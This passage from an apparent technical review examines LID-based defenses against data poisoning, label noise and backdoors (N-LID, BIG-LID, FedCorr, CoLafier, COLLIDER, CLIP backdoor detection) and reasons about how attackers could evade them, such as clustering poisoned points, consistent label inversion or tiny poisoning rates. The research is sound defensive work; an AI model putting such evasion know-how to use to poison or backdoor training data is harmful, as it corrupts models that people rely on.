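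For a point that does leave, the effect is easy to calculate. If clean data evenly fill an m-dimensional surface and the attacker lifts a point to height h above it, the number of points within radius r of the new position is proportional to (r² − h²)^(m/2). Putting this into the definition of LID gives

LID at radius r = m / (1 − (h/r)²).

Lifting the point by a tenth of the radius raises the local dimension by 1 percent. Lifting it by half the radius raises the dimension by a third, and lifting it by nine-tenths makes it more than five times as large. In the earlier example of a point with neighbors at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, if the attacker moves the point half a unit at right angles to all four neighbors, the estimate rises only from 1.7 to 1.8. If the attacker moves it 4 units instead, the distances become 4.1, 4.5, 5.0 and 5.7, and the estimate rises to 5.9.

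Weerasinghe and colleagues report that their bounds held in tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10. This supports the inequalities, but a valid lower bound isn't enough for a filter. Clean points also vary in LID, so a moved point stands out only if its LID is higher than most of theirs.

### Small moves, flipped labels and many points at once

Large moves off the surface should therefore be detectable, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden has little reason to make them. Even a move of half the radius increases the estimate by only one third, which with 20 neighbors is about one and a half standard errors.

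Small moves can still do a lot in high-dimensional data. A 2020 theorem by Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues concerns how far an attacker must move a point to change its rank among the neighbors of a query. To turn the k_x-th nearest neighbor into the k_t-th, the attacker must shorten its distance to the query by a fraction of about

1 − (k_t/k_x)^(1/LID).

Making the hundredth neighbor the nearest takes a move of 60 percent of the distance where the LID is 5, but only 14 percent where it is 30. Furon (2022), who coauthored the theorem, disputes its claim that any slightly longer move is certain to succeed in *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality*. By his formula, a move of exactly the size the theorem gives succeeds about 37 percent of the time. Where the LID is 30, lengthening the move from 14 to 19 percent of the distance raises the chance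 to about 85 percent. Furon agrees that the required move shrinks as LID rises, and he found values above 30 common in features a neural network extracted from CIFAR and ImageNet pictures.

An attacker can also spread the damage over more points. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, argue that this is often the better strategy, because a defender who notices the attack may throw away the whole training set. If the data come from sensors of the same make, a single vulnerability may let the attacker compromise many of them with little extra effort. The attacker can then poison many points by small amounts, and a bound that rises with the size of each move does little to help the defender.

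A label flip does not move the raw input, so δ is zero. The bounds could apply to a network's features, but the defender would have to measure LID after the network had started to fit the wrong label.

Large numbers of poisoned points cause a different problem, because the bounds describe what happens when an attacker moves a single point and leaves its neighbors in place.

Even where the bounds apply, they limit a point's LID, not the error of the trained model. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues list BIG-LID, the nonlinear regression defense, among methods with provable robustness guarantees, but the BIG-LID paper proves no limit on the damage an attacker can do.

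### Opposite signs in two regression defenses

According to the bounds, poisoned points should have high LID. This was already the usual expectation for altered test inputs, and *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2022) repeats it for recordings of brain activity. BIG-LID also follows it, flagging the group of influential points with the higher LID. N-LID, from a year earlier, instead flags points whose LID is low relative to their neighbors', such as the poisoned house sale, where the ratio of the neighbors' LID to its own is 2.89.

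The two methods can therefore treat the same point in opposite ways. If an isolated poisoned point has an LID of 12.5 and its neighbors average 1.7, its N-LID is 0.14. BIG-LID would flag it as suspicious if it was influential enough to be examined. The uninformed version of N-LID gives full weight to the point with the lowest ratio in the training set, so this point would keep nearly all of its influence.

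N-LID treats low LID as suspicious partly because it is modeled on the local outlier factor. That factor divides the average density around a point's neighbors by the density around the point itself, so a high score means that the point lies in a sparse spot. N-LID replaces density with LID, so a point scores high when its LID is low relative to that of its neighbors. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) describes a simplified outlier factor and uses it to find backdoor images in sparse neighborhoods. This version uses distances to the k-th neighbor, with the suspect point's own distance in the numerator. If N-LID had been modeled on that formula, high LID would have been suspicious instead.

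This explains the form of the ratio but not the measurements. The N-LID paper argues only that a poisoned point's LID should differ substantially from its neighbors', which could mean higher or lower. Weerasinghe and colleagues chose the direction after observing that poisoned points had larger ratios, so something in those experiments must have given the poisoned points unusually low LID.

### A poisoned point with two close companions

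Poisoned points that are close together have low LID estimates. Suppose a poisoned point's four nearest neighbors lie at distances 0.1, 0.1, 4 and 4, and the first two are also poisoned. Dividing by the largest distance gives 0.025, 0.025, 1 and 1. The logarithms are −3.69, −3.69, 0 and 0, their average is −1.84, and the estimate is 0.54. The isolated point with neighbors at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4 had an estimate of 12.5. Both points are about equally far from the clean data, so the difference in their estimates comes from the two nearby poisoned points.

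The estimate is low because the number of neighbors barely grows over most of the neighborhood. Two points lie within 0.1 of the poisoned point, and the next two are both at a distance of 4, so the count stays at two while the radius grows almost 40-fold. The formula averages over this whole range, and the long gap dominates the result.

Larger neighborhoods give the same pattern. Let some of a point's k neighbors be companions at one-fortieth of the neighborhood's radius, and let the rest be spaced like the neighbors of the isolated point. The estimate then depends only on the companions' share:

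| Companions' share of the k neighbors | LID estimate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5 |
| 1% | 8.6 |
| 5% | 3.8 |
| 10% | 2.3 |
| 25% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 0.5 |

With 20 neighbors, one companion makes up 5 percent of the neighborhood and cuts the LID estimate by more than two-thirds. Furon describes the same effect in searches of web images, where a few near-copies of a picture can be much closer to it than everything else. He notes that the estimate stays reliable if the close group is much smaller than k.

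The pattern changes again when a point has at least k companions in its group, because all of its nearest neighbors then belong to the group and the estimate describes the group's internal shape. Poison spread evenly over a small three-dimensional region would then have an LID of about 3 and an N-LID of about 1, both of which could look normal. The N-LID experiments used values of k from 10 to 99, and the attacker could control up to 20 percent of the training set, or 210 poisoned points beside 840 clean ones. That is enough points to fill any of those neighborhoods.

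### Where the companions could come from

The two papers' attacks give some reason to expect more companions in the N-LID tests. The attack in the N-LID tests could move features anywhere within their permitted range, and the most effective points tend to lie near the range's corners. Several points pushed toward the same corner would become companions. Machine has six features, so it has only 64 corners. House has 274 features and far too many corners for points to share one by chance, so its poisoned points would group only if the attack pushed them in similar directions. The poisoned house sale did have three neighbors with LID estimates close to its own, which would fit a small group, but the plot does not show whether those neighbors were poisoned.

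Poisoned points can also have close companions because of how the attack builds them. It copies randomly chosen training points, alters the copies and adds them to the training set, leaving the originals in place. A copy whose features change only slightly therefore has its clean original as a close companion. Such small changes are likely when the attack mainly alters the response value. In the house-sale example, a single neighbor at about 27 percent of the neighborhood's radius would be enough to reduce an ordinary LID of 15 to 5.2, assuming the estimate used ten neighbors.

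The effect of moving such a copy would then reverse as the move gets longer. After a short move, the nearby original lowers the LID estimate. After a long move off the surface, the original is no longer especially close, and the estimate rises as the bounds predict. The first row of the table of bounds shows the short-move case, since a small δ places the original position close to b.

BIG-LID's attack also starts from copies, but it limits how far each coordinate can move, and the attacker controls at most 10 percent of the data. This keeps the poison scattered around randomly chosen starting points, so it is less likely to form groups. A point with many coordinates can still move a considerable distance. If each of 275 coordinates can change by 0.1, the point can move 0.1 × √275, or about 1.7, in a space where every feature runs from 0 to 1. Such a copy could end up as far from its original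 as from other clean points, which would naturally give it a high LID. However, Weerasinghe and colleagues point out in the BIG-LID paper that an attacker can also choose directions that leave LID almost unchanged or reduce it.

These explanations fit the published results, but neither paper tests them or reports the distances between poisoned points. A simple test would repeat the N-LID experiment with only one poisoned point, after removing that point's original from the data. If companions cause the low LID, the poisoned point's ratio should fall below 1.

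### The number of neighbors and the rest of the data

The choice of k can change whether the same point is judged to be poisoned. If a poisoned point has five others close to it, the estimate at k = 5 describes only that group. At k = 20, those five make up a quarter of the neighborhood and the estimate is about 1.0. At k = 100, they make up 5 percent and the estimate is about 3.8. The BIG-LID paper gives no value for k, so its choice cannot be compared with N-LID's.

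Estimating LID in random batches complicates this further, because most of a point's companions will be in other batches. If a training set of 1,050 points is split into batches of about 100, a poisoned point with five companions has roughly a 61 percent chance of landing in a batch with none of them. The point then looks isolated and gets a high LID estimate, whereas even one companion in the batch makes the estimate low. Averaging over several batches could produce an unremarkable value in between.

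BIG-LID also compares LID across the whole data set, while N-LID compares each point's LID with that of its surroundings, so both can flag the same point. If most clean points have an LID of about 3, but one region averages 15, a poisoned point near that region with an LID of 5.2 is high for the data set and low for its neighborhood. This could reconcile the two methods on some data, but a difference between data sets cannot be the whole explanation, because both papers include tests on House.

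### Which end of the range to distrust

A defender therefore needs to know how the poisoned points are likely to be arranged before deciding which LID values are suspicious. High LID is the better warning sign if the attacker can add only a few scattered points and must move them far from the clean data to do harm. Low LID is more suspicious if the attacker can submit altered copies of existing records or many similar points. Once the number of similar points approaches k, neither high nor low LID reliably indicates poisoning.

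Clean data can also have very low or very high LID. Web collections often contain near-copies of the same image, and repeated measurements from one machine can be almost identical, so both will have low LID without any attack. Rare but valid records can have high LID for the same reason that isolated poison does. A defender who gives less weight to points at both extremes will catch more kinds of poison but also reduce the weight of both kinds of clean data. Low values need particular caution because Furon found that the estimator fitted his theoretical model less well where LID was below 10.

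A defender can check for some of this before training. If a few near-duplicates are hiding a poisoned point, removing them should raise its LID estimate. Recomputing LID with several values of k would help find groups of poisoned points, because the estimate changes sharply when k passes the size of the group. A defender who knows how many records each contributor supplied can also set k well above the largest contribution, so that no single contributor can fill a neighborhood.

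## 2022–2024: cleaning wrong labels by client and by sample

D2L, the 2018 method for noisy labels, relies on a single average LID and cannot locate the wrong labels. FedCorr (2022) instead computes a LID score for each contributor of data, and CoLafier (2024) computes one for each training example. Both try to correct wrong labels, whereas the defenses for support vector machines and regression only reduce the influence of suspect points.

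### One score per client

Federated learning trains a shared model on data that stay with their owners, called clients. A server sends the model to the clients. Each client trains it on its own data and returns the new weights, which the server averages. The standard version, FedAvg, gives clients with more data a larger share in the average. The server never sees the labels, so it cannot check them.

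*FedCorr* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) has each client send one extra number, the average LID of its prediction vectors. After training, the client runs the model on all its examples to get these vectors, which list the probability of each class. It estimates each vector's LID from its 20 nearest neighbors, then takes the average. With correct labels, most vectors end up close to certainty in one class, such as 100 percent "cat". Wrong labels pull vectors away from these points in different directions, so the vectors spread over more dimensions and the average LID rises.

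FedCorr repeats this measurement several times (five on CIFAR-10), and the server adds up each client's scores. Suppose a clean client scores 5, 4, 4, 5 and 6, and a noisy one scores 8, 7, 7, 7 and 6.5. Their final scores are almost equal, but their totals are 24 and 35.5. Xu and colleagues found in their experiments that the scores of clean and noisy clients began to overlap after the fourth round, while the totals remained separate. They suggest that the model had begun to overfit and that earlier corrections had made the less noisy clients look clean.

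The server then fits a mixture of two Gaussians to the totals, much as BIG-LID does with individual points, and treats the clients in the group with higher totals as noisy.

FedCorr uses losses, not LID, to decide which of a noisy client's labels to change, because a model tends to have a high loss on a wrong label. The client fits another two-part mixture to the losses of its examples. If 300 of its 500 images fall into the high-loss group, its estimated noise level is 60 percent. In the CIFAR experiments, the client would then take the 150 images with the highest losses and relabel those for which the shared model gives some class a probability of at least 0.5.

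After these rounds, the server trains the model only on clients with an estimated noise level of at most 10 percent. The remaining clients use the improved model to correct more labels, and then all clients train together.

### FedCorr's results and what produced them

Xu and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients and CIFAR-100 among 50. In the tests below, each noisy client had between 50 and 100 percent of its labels replaced at random. With 80 percent of clients noisy, this affects about 60 percent of all labels, although on CIFAR-10 one replacement in ten is correct by chance. FedProx is a variant of FedAvg that keeps each client's model close to the shared one. The accuracies, in percent, were:

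| Data set | Noisy clients | FedAvg | FedProx | FedCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 93.11 | 92.28 | 93.82 |
| | 40% | 88.31 | 88.20 | 94.15 |
| | 60% | 81.22 | 85.25 | 92.50 |
| | 80% | 72.00 | 80.59 | 90.59 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0% | 72.41 | 71.93 | 72.56 |
| | 40% | 64.41 | 65.09 | 74.43 |
| | 60% | 53.51 | 57.51 | 66.78 |
| | 80% | 44.45 | 51.24 | 59.10 |

FedCorr also led by at least 7 points on CIFAR-10 when clients held different mixtures of classes. Its lead was much smaller on Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing pictures with real labeling errors, where it reached 72.55 percent, compared with 71.78 for the next-best federated method and 70.49 for FedAvg.

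It is unclear how much LID contributes to these results, because Xu and colleagues removed six components of FedCorr one at a time but never replaced the LID score with something simpler, such as each client's average loss. On CIFAR-10, removing label correction lowered accuracy by only 0.3 to 1.8 points, while removing the training stage restricted to cleaner clients lowered it by 1 to 7 points. LID may therefore help more by selecting clients for training than by identifying those whose labels need correction.

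The training schedule mattered most. During the measurement rounds, FedCorr trains on one client at a time, so each score reflects that client's data rather than an average over several. Without this schedule, accuracy fell by 8 to 18 points, and FedCorr did worse than FedAvg in six of the seven noise settings. Even with no noisy clients, the schedule raised accuracy by nearly 8 points, so it does more than help find wrong labels.

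Other researchers still use FedCorr as a baseline, as in *FedCova* (2026), but its results vary. *FedSIR* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports one CIFAR-10 setting with 30 percent noise where FedCorr reached 62.46 percent accuracy and FedAvg reached 73.67 percent. FedCorr also needs some reasonably clean clients for its second stage. *FedClean* (2025), a later label-correction method, does not need them.

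### Malicious clients

Xu and colleagues did not test FedCorr against an attacker. The closest case they discuss is a "freeloader", who assigns random labels to unlabeled data and submits it so that FedCorr will label it for free.

In a 2026 conference paper, *Federated Learning for Robust Malware Detection under Noisy Labels and Malicious Sybils*, Augello, De Paola and Lo Re included malicious clients. Their data were 78,137 Android applications, which the model had to classify as malware or harmless. The attacker controlled a share of the 100 clients and inverted every label they held. Some honest clients also had random errors. FedCorr was more robust than FedAvg when less than about 30 percent of all labels were wrong, but its performance collapsed above that. In one test, where 40 percent of clients were malicious and another 30 percent had half their labels wrong, FedCorr's corrections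 increased the number of wrong labels because the shared model had learned from the incorrect majority.

Augello and colleagues were promoting a competing defense, and they do not report which clients FedCorr identified as noisy. Still, there is reason to expect LID to miss this attack, because FedCorr's score responds to inconsistent labels and an attacker's labels can be perfectly consistent. If a model trained on the true labels gives an application the probabilities (0.9, 0.1), one trained on inverted labels would give (0.1, 0.9). Swapping the two numbers in every vector doesn't change the distances between vectors, so the LID score stays the same. A client that has fully fitted its inverted labels would therefore look as clean as an honest one. With more classes, exchanging all the "cat" and "dog" labels would have the same effect.

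The attacker in this test did not try to influence the score. Doing so might be easy, since each client computes its own score and the server cannot verify it. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that a client who joins late has a lower total, so the server may mistake a noisy newcomer for a clean client. The noisy client in the earlier example would have a total of only 13.5 if it had joined for the last two rounds.

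### A network that sees the label

In *CoLafier*, Zhang, Hu and Rundensteiner (2024) set out to score each training example. They overlook K-LID-SVM, the 2020 defense that weighted individual points by cross-class LID, when they write that nobody had yet used LID to find mislabeled samples. Their way of incorporating the label is new, however, because CoLafier gives it to a neural network as an input.

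This network, LID-dis, turns the image and its given label into separate lists of numbers of the same length. It adds the two lists, rescales the result, and is trained to predict the given label from it. The network could do this by copying the label and ignoring the image. Zhang and colleagues therefore also train it to predict the given label when the image is paired with a randomly chosen different one, so it has to use the image to succeed at both tasks.

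CoLafier computes LID from the combined list, using neighbors within a batch of 128 examples. On CIFAR-10, mislabeled examples tended to have higher scores than correctly labeled ones under three kinds of noise. Zhang and colleagues observed this but did not derive it. It probably happens because a cat labeled "cat" has many similar pairs nearby, while a cat labeled "dog" resembles other cats in its image and dogs in its label. The mislabeled cat would then lie between the two groups, like an isolated point, and get a high LID estimate.

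If that is right, consistent mislabeling should be harder to detect. A batch of 128 contains about 13 cats. If 40 percent of them are labeled "dog", the batch has about five mislabeled cats, enough to be close neighbors of one another and lower their scores.

### From scores to weights and new labels

CoLafier creates two altered versions of each image, by cropping and flipping for example, and computes a LID score for each. It converts the scores to weights,

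w = (q_high − LID) / (q_high − q_low)

where q_low and q_high are low and high percentiles of the scores in the batch. It sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. The two versions' weights, w₁ and w₂, then determine how much of each kind of training the example gets:

- clean = the smaller of w₁ and w₂
- hard = |w₁ − w₂|
- noisy = 1 − the larger of w₁ and w₂

With q_low = 2 and q_high = 10, an image that scores 4 in one version and 6 in the other has weights of 0.75 and 0.5. Its clean share is 0.5, and its hard and noisy shares are 0.25 each.

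The clean share uses ordinary cross-entropy loss. The hard share, which is large when the two versions disagree, uses a loss that limits the penalty for contradicting the label. If the network gives the labeled class a probability of 0.01, cross-entropy is 4.6 and this loss is 1.4. For the noisy share, CoLafier pastes part of another image into the original and trains on both labels in proportion, which weakens each label's influence.

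When weighting starts, q_high is the 5th percentile, so only the examples with the lowest LID scores get any clean share. Over 30 epochs, q_high rises to the highest score in the batch. From then on, one extreme score can raise the clean share of every other example. CoLafier shares this weakness with N-LID's uninformed weights.

A second network, LID-gen, is an ordinary classifier that sees only the image. It suggests a label, and LID-dis processes the image again with that suggestion. CoLafier then compares the suggestion with the current label by computing

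t = w · (2 − Δ)/2

for each, where w comes from the LID score as before and Δ measures how much the two networks' predictions differ, from 0 to 2. Suppose the current label "dog" has w = 0.3 and Δ = 1.2, so t = 0.12. The suggestion "cat" has w = 0.8 and Δ = 0.2, so t = 0.72. CoLafier changes the label to "cat" if the suggestion also wins for the other version of the image and is the same class in both. After training, users need only LID-gen.

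### Results by type of noise

Zhang and colleagues tested four kinds of wrong labels. Symmetric noise replaces labels at random, and asymmetric noise replaces them with a neighboring class. Instance-dependent noise makes the error depend on the image. CIFAR-10N contains real mistakes by human annotators, and about 40 percent of the labels in its "worst" version are wrong. The strongest competitors were DivideMix, which treats suspected examples as unlabeled, and DISC, a 2023 method that selects and corrects examples without LID. The accuracies on CIFAR-10, in percent, were:

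| Noise | Cross-entropy | DivideMix | DISC | CoLafier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric 20% | 83.31 | 92.87 | 95.99 | 95.32 |
| Symmetric 50% | 56.41 | 94.75 | 95.03 | 93.64 |
| Symmetric 80% | 18.52 | 81.25 | 81.84 | 84.42 |
| Asymmetric 40% | 77.06 | 91.88 | 94.20 | 94.67 |
| Instance-dependent 20% | 83.93 | 92.95 | 96.34 | 95.73 |
| Instance-dependent 40% | 67.64 | 94.99 | 95.27 | 94.66 |
| Instance-dependent 60% | 43.83 | 89.30 | 91.15 | 92.45 |
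| CIFAR-10N, worst | 77.69 | – | 90.20 | 92.65 |

CoLafier beat DISC at the highest rate of each kind of noise and lost to it at the lower rates. Its advantage under heavy noise may partly reflect the settings, because Zhang and colleagues ran DivideMix and DISC throughout with settings meant for the middle rates. They did this because they assumed that a defender doesn't know the noise rate. That is a reasonable test for practical use, but it doesn't show how the methods compare when each is well tuned. CoLafier also came fourth at 50 percent symmetric noise, although the paper claims it was always among the top three under symmetric and asymmetric noise.

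The asymmetric result is encouraging, since consistent errors could have been a weak point. But those errors follow a fixed rule, regardless of how much damage each one does. Zhang and colleagues did not test flips chosen by an attacker.

The ablations did not isolate the contribution of LID either, because every variant kept the LID scores and none replaced them with the loss or the network's confidence. Under 40 percent instance-dependent noise, accuracy fell from 94.66 to 84.31 percent when the method used one version of each image instead of two, and to 91.06 percent when it dropped both the hard and noisy losses. DISC reached a higher accuracy, 95.27 percent, on the same noise without using LID.

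### Later methods

*FedLID*, by Kang, Hu and Li, which a journal accepted in June 2026, is the strongest later method that uses LID to clean labels. It brought per-example scores into federated learning. Kang, Hu and Li object to treating a high loss as a sign of a wrong label, as FedCorr does within each client, because correctly labeled examples of a rare class can also have high losses. Instead, each client uses LID to rate the credibility of its own examples and does not have to send a score to the server. The client relabels examples that are very likely mislabeled with the shared model's predictions and limits the influence of doubtful ones.

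Kang and colleagues report better results than existing methods on label errors designed to imitate human mistakes. To create these errors, they train a moderately accurate network on clean data and replace labels with the wrong classes that it predicts as most likely. On handwritten digits divided among five clients, mislabeled examples had higher LID than clean ones in every client, whether or not the clients held similar mixtures of digits.

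In *An edge‐assisted federated contrastive learning method with local intrinsic dimensionality*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues use LID both to find noisy clients and to weight their contributions to the shared model. They list malicious tampering among the causes of wrong labels, but their method, like FedCorr, depends on telling noisy clients from clean ones, which may fail when a malicious client's labels are consistent.

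The evidence for FedLID's main advantage is also incomplete. Kang and colleagues' curves compare mislabeled examples with clean ones in general. They don't separately show correctly labeled examples of rare classes, which are the difficult case for a loss-based method and could also have a high LID.

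## Since 2022: filtering backdoor samples in deep networks

Researchers judged the label-cleaning methods mainly by test accuracy, which does not reveal a backdoor because the model fails only when the trigger is present. Backdoor studies therefore also report the attack success rate, which is how often the model assigns test images from other classes to the attacker's target class once the trigger is added.

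Backdoor attacks also need very little poisoned data. An attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy has to outweigh correct examples in many places, but clean data contain no examples of the trigger that would weaken its learned association with "airplane". Huang and colleagues report that poisoning 0.01 percent of the training data can be enough to backdoor CLIP, a model that learns from images and their captions. That is 300 pairs in a set of 3 million. Even if the poisoned pairs had ten times the LID of the rest, an average LID like the one D2L uses would rise by only 0.09 percent.

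### Training on a chosen subset

Jin and colleagues had already used LID to detect backdoor samples in 2020, but their features came from a network trained on clean data, which a defender with only suspect data does not have. *COLLIDER* (Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie, 2022) instead measures LID in the network being trained and uses it to choose the training examples for each epoch. Erfani had also worked on N-LID, the linear regression defense.

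COLLIDER selects a coreset, a small subset that can stand in for the full data, favoring examples with low LID and gradients close to those of the clean majority. Earlier work had found that poisoned examples have larger gradients that point in different directions, while clean examples tend to lie close together. Dolatabadi and colleagues plotted the gradients for CIFAR-10 with a small checkerboard trigger and saw the same pattern.

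Using gradients alone, the method picks a subset S of at most m examples that minimizes

Σ_i min_{j∈S} d_ij

where d_ij is the distance between the gradients of examples i and j. Each training example i counts its distance to the nearest chosen example j, so the best choices have many others close to them.

Suppose the gradients are the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 12, and the last belongs to a poisoned example. If the method may keep only one, it keeps 3, for a total distance of 13, whereas keeping 12 would give a total of 38. If it may keep two, the best pair includes 12, because leaving an isolated example without a close representative adds a large distance to the total. A larger subset can therefore let in the scattered examples that the method is meant to exclude. The gradients are also informative only early in training. Dolatabadi and colleagues found that the difference between clean and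 poisoned gradients gradually disappeared after the first few epochs.

They added LID to keep the selection working after that. They argue that a successful backdoor moves poisoned samples into a region away from all clean ones, and that this region should have a higher dimension. In support, they cite a theorem by Amsaleg and colleagues, but it shows that points with high LID can be attacked with smaller perturbations, not that an attack raises LID. An isolated group can also have low LID if its members are close together, as in the earlier examples of poisoned points with companions.

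The measurements are better evidence. Under three attacks, poisoned images generally had higher LID than clean ones during training. The gap was smaller for an attack with faint triggers, but in all three, only poisoned images had the highest values.

With LID included, the method minimizes

Σ_i min_{j∈S} [d_ij + λ·LID(x_j)]

where λ is 0.01. If an image could be represented by a neighbor with a gradient distance of 0.05 and an LID of 30, the cost is 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.35. Another neighbor with a gradient distance of 0.10 and an LID of 10 costs only 0.20, so the method prefers it, although its gradient is farther away.

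COLLIDER selects a new subset of training examples from each class at the start of every epoch. Finding the best subset would take far too long, so it uses a greedy algorithm to find a good one. For the first 30 or 50 epochs it uses only gradients, since LID means little until the network has learned useful features. After that, it also estimates each example's LID from neighbors with the same label and averages the estimates over several epochs.

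It also starts permanently deleting the examples with the highest average LID, a few in each epoch, until only enough remain to fill the subset. If the subset is 30 percent of the data, this eventually removes 35,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Only about 500 images were poisoned in the main tests, so at least 34,500 of the deleted images were clean.

### COLLIDER's results by attack

Dolatabadi and colleagues tested five kinds of trigger. BadNets stamps a checkerboard on images from any class and changes their labels to the target class. The label-consistent attack alters images from the target class without changing their labels. It makes them hard to recognize and adds a faint trigger in each corner, so the network comes to rely on the trigger. The other three triggers were a pattern of sinusoidal strips, a patch from the HTBA attack, and WaNet's slight warping of the whole image.

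The poisoned share below refers to the target class only. Ten percent of one CIFAR-10 class is about 1 percent of the whole set. Each cell gives accuracy on clean images, then the attack success rate, both in percent:

| Attack (data set) | Poisoned share of class | Ordinary training | Gradients only | COLLIDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (CIFAR-10) | 10% | 92.19 / 99.98 | 84.86 / 74.93 | 80.66 / 4.80 |
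| Label-consistent (CIFAR-10) | 10% | 92.46 / 100 | 83.87 / 7.78 | 82.11 / 5.19 |
| Sinusoidal strips (SVHN) | 10% | 95.79 / 77.35 | 92.30 / 24.30 | 89.74 / 6.20 |
| HTBA (12 ImageNet classes) | 40% | 91.43 / 49.36 | 87.29 / 37.63 | 85.15 / 19.11 |
| WaNet (CIFAR-10) | 40% | 91.63 / 92.24 | 86.04 / 5.73 | 84.27 / 4.29 |

COLLIDER cut the attack success rate to about 4 to 6 percent in four of the five cases, but on the ImageNet classes the trigger still worked almost one time in five. Clean accuracy fell by 6 to 12 points, which the paper calls a slight reduction. A method that trains the network twice and looks for poison without neighborhoods did better on both attacks in the main CIFAR-10 tests, with almost no loss of accuracy, though it failed against the sinusoidal strips. COLLIDER trains the network only once and took 22 percent less time on average.

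The settings also differed between attacks, although a defender does not know which attack to expect. LID was introduced at epoch 30 for BadNets and the strips but at epoch 50 for the label-consistent and HTBA triggers, and the subset was larger for the strips and WaNet. The paper's rule is to introduce LID once validation accuracy is steady. The paper lists needing no clean validation data among the method's advantages, but its appendix describes the held-out set used to select models as clean.

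To recover some accuracy, Dolatabadi and colleagues returned the excluded images to training without their labels and let the network assign its own. On BadNets, this raised accuracy to 84.67 percent and left the attack success rate at 4.10 percent, but on the strips it raised the attack success rate from 6.20 to 31.17 percent. Poisoned images still contain the trigger without their labels, and a network that has partly learned the trigger may give them the attacker's label. When the labeled subset was random instead of selected, the BadNets attack succeeded 99.57 percent of the time, so using fewer labels does not by itself remove a backdoor.

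### What the LID term adds

The effect of adding LID, shown by the difference between the last two columns of the table, is largest on BadNets, where the attack success rate falls from 74.93 to 4.80 percent. But the gradient-only result on BadNets had a standard deviation of 34.6 points over five runs, so gradients alone sometimes did much better than their average. The improvements on the strips and on HTBA are also clear. On the label-consistent attack and WaNet, the difference is smaller than the variation between runs. Adding LID lowered clean accuracy by a further 2 to 4 points in every case.

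An ablation on BadNets tracked the share of poisoned images that each method excluded during training. With the gradient-only method, this share rose during the first epochs and then suddenly dropped. After adding LID at epoch 30, COLLIDER kept the share high until the end. The two methods excluded nearly the same percentage of the poisoned images, but their attack success rates differed widely. This is plausible for a backdoor. If a class contains 500 poisoned images, excluding 95 percent leaves 25 in training and excluding 99 percent leaves 5, and the network may learn the trigger from 25 but not from 5.

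However, the algorithm introduces the LID penalty and the permanent deletions in the same epoch, so the comparison does not show which of them excludes the poisoned images. The deletions could well matter more, because a deleted image cannot be selected again even if its gradient later favors it. Dolatabadi and colleagues also did not try replacing LID with a simpler measure, such as the distance to the k-th neighbor. Their results support using feature geometry as well as gradients, but not LID in particular.

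COLLIDER gave much weaker protection when it kept more of the data. With LID computed from 20 neighbors, the BadNets attack success rate was 2.99 percent when COLLIDER kept 20 percent of the data, 14.57 percent when it kept 30 percent, and 67.01 percent when it kept 50 percent. Computing LID from more neighbors gave better protection. The attack success rate rose with the amount of poison, even though a 30 percent subset leaves out 70 percent of each class and so could in principle exclude poison making up as much as 70 percent of the target class.

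### Poisoned pairs in CLIP

Keeping only 30 percent of the data makes little sense when one example in 10,000 is poisoned. Huang and colleagues studied this case in CLIP, which has one network for images and another for captions. Training pulls the features of an image toward those of its own caption and away from those of the other captions in the batch. An attacker can add a trigger to a few hundred varied images and give them all captions about bananas. After training, the model places any image with the trigger close to captions about bananas.

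CLIP's training captions come from the web, so there are no fixed classes to compare and no short list of correct labels. Huang and colleagues therefore studied where poisoned images lie in the feature space of a CLIP model trained on the poisoned data, and found that they have far sparser neighborhoods than clean images. The features of a triggered dog photograph reflect both the dog and the target caption, and at a low poisoning rate few other images combine the two.

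LID depends only on the ratios between distances, so it does not measure sparsity. Huang and colleagues compared plain LID with three detectors that use the size of the distances.

The simplest score is the distance from a point x to its k-th nearest neighbor, written kdist(x). It is high for all points in sparse regions, including clean pictures of rare subjects.

The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) compares that distance with the same distance for each neighbor o:

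SLOF(x) = (1/k) Σ kdist(x)/kdist(o)

A score near 1 means that x is about as isolated as its neighbors. A score of 2 means that the distance from x to its kth nearest neighbor is twice the corresponding distance for its neighbors.

Dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO), the 2024 method of Anderberg and colleagues, raises each ratio to the power of the neighbor's LID:

DAO(x) = (1/k) Σ [kdist(x)/kdist(o)]^LID(o)

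The exponent turns a ratio of distances into a ratio of densities. In five dimensions, a ball of twice the radius holds 2⁵, or 32, times as many points. If only k points lie within a radius of x that would contain 32k points around its neighbor, the region around x is 32 times as sparse. SLOF is the same formula with every dimension set to 1.

### Is it LID or sparsity?

A small example shows how the four scores differ. Suppose an ordinary clean point has its four nearest neighbors at distances 1.2, 1.6, 1.9 and 2, which gives an LID estimate of 5.1. Its neighbors are just like it. The other rows change the distances or the surroundings:

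| Point | Distances to its four neighbors | kdist | LID | SLOF | DAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clean point | 1.2, 1.6, 1.9, 2 | 2 | 5.1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Clean point in a sparse region | 2.4, 3.2, 3.8, 4 | 4 | 5.1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Isolated poison, distances doubled | 2.4, 3.2, 3.8, 4 | 4 | 5.1 | 2.0 | 34 |
| Isolated poison, distances nearly equal | 3.4, 3.6, 3.8, 4 | 4 | 12.5 | 2.0 | 34 |
| Poison with two close companions | 0.1, 0.1, 4, 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 18 |
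| Poison inside a tight group | 0.06, 0.08, 0.095, 0.1 | 0.1 | 5.1 | 1.0 | 1 |

The isolated poisoned points lie near ordinary clean ones with a k-th-neighbor distance (kdist) of 2 and an LID of 5.1. SLOF and DAO score them well above the clean points in both cases, but plain LID does not detect the one whose distances are doubled. LID is high for one poisoned point and low for the one with two companions, while SLOF and DAO are above 1 for both. Kdist cannot separate isolated poison from a clean point in a sparse region.

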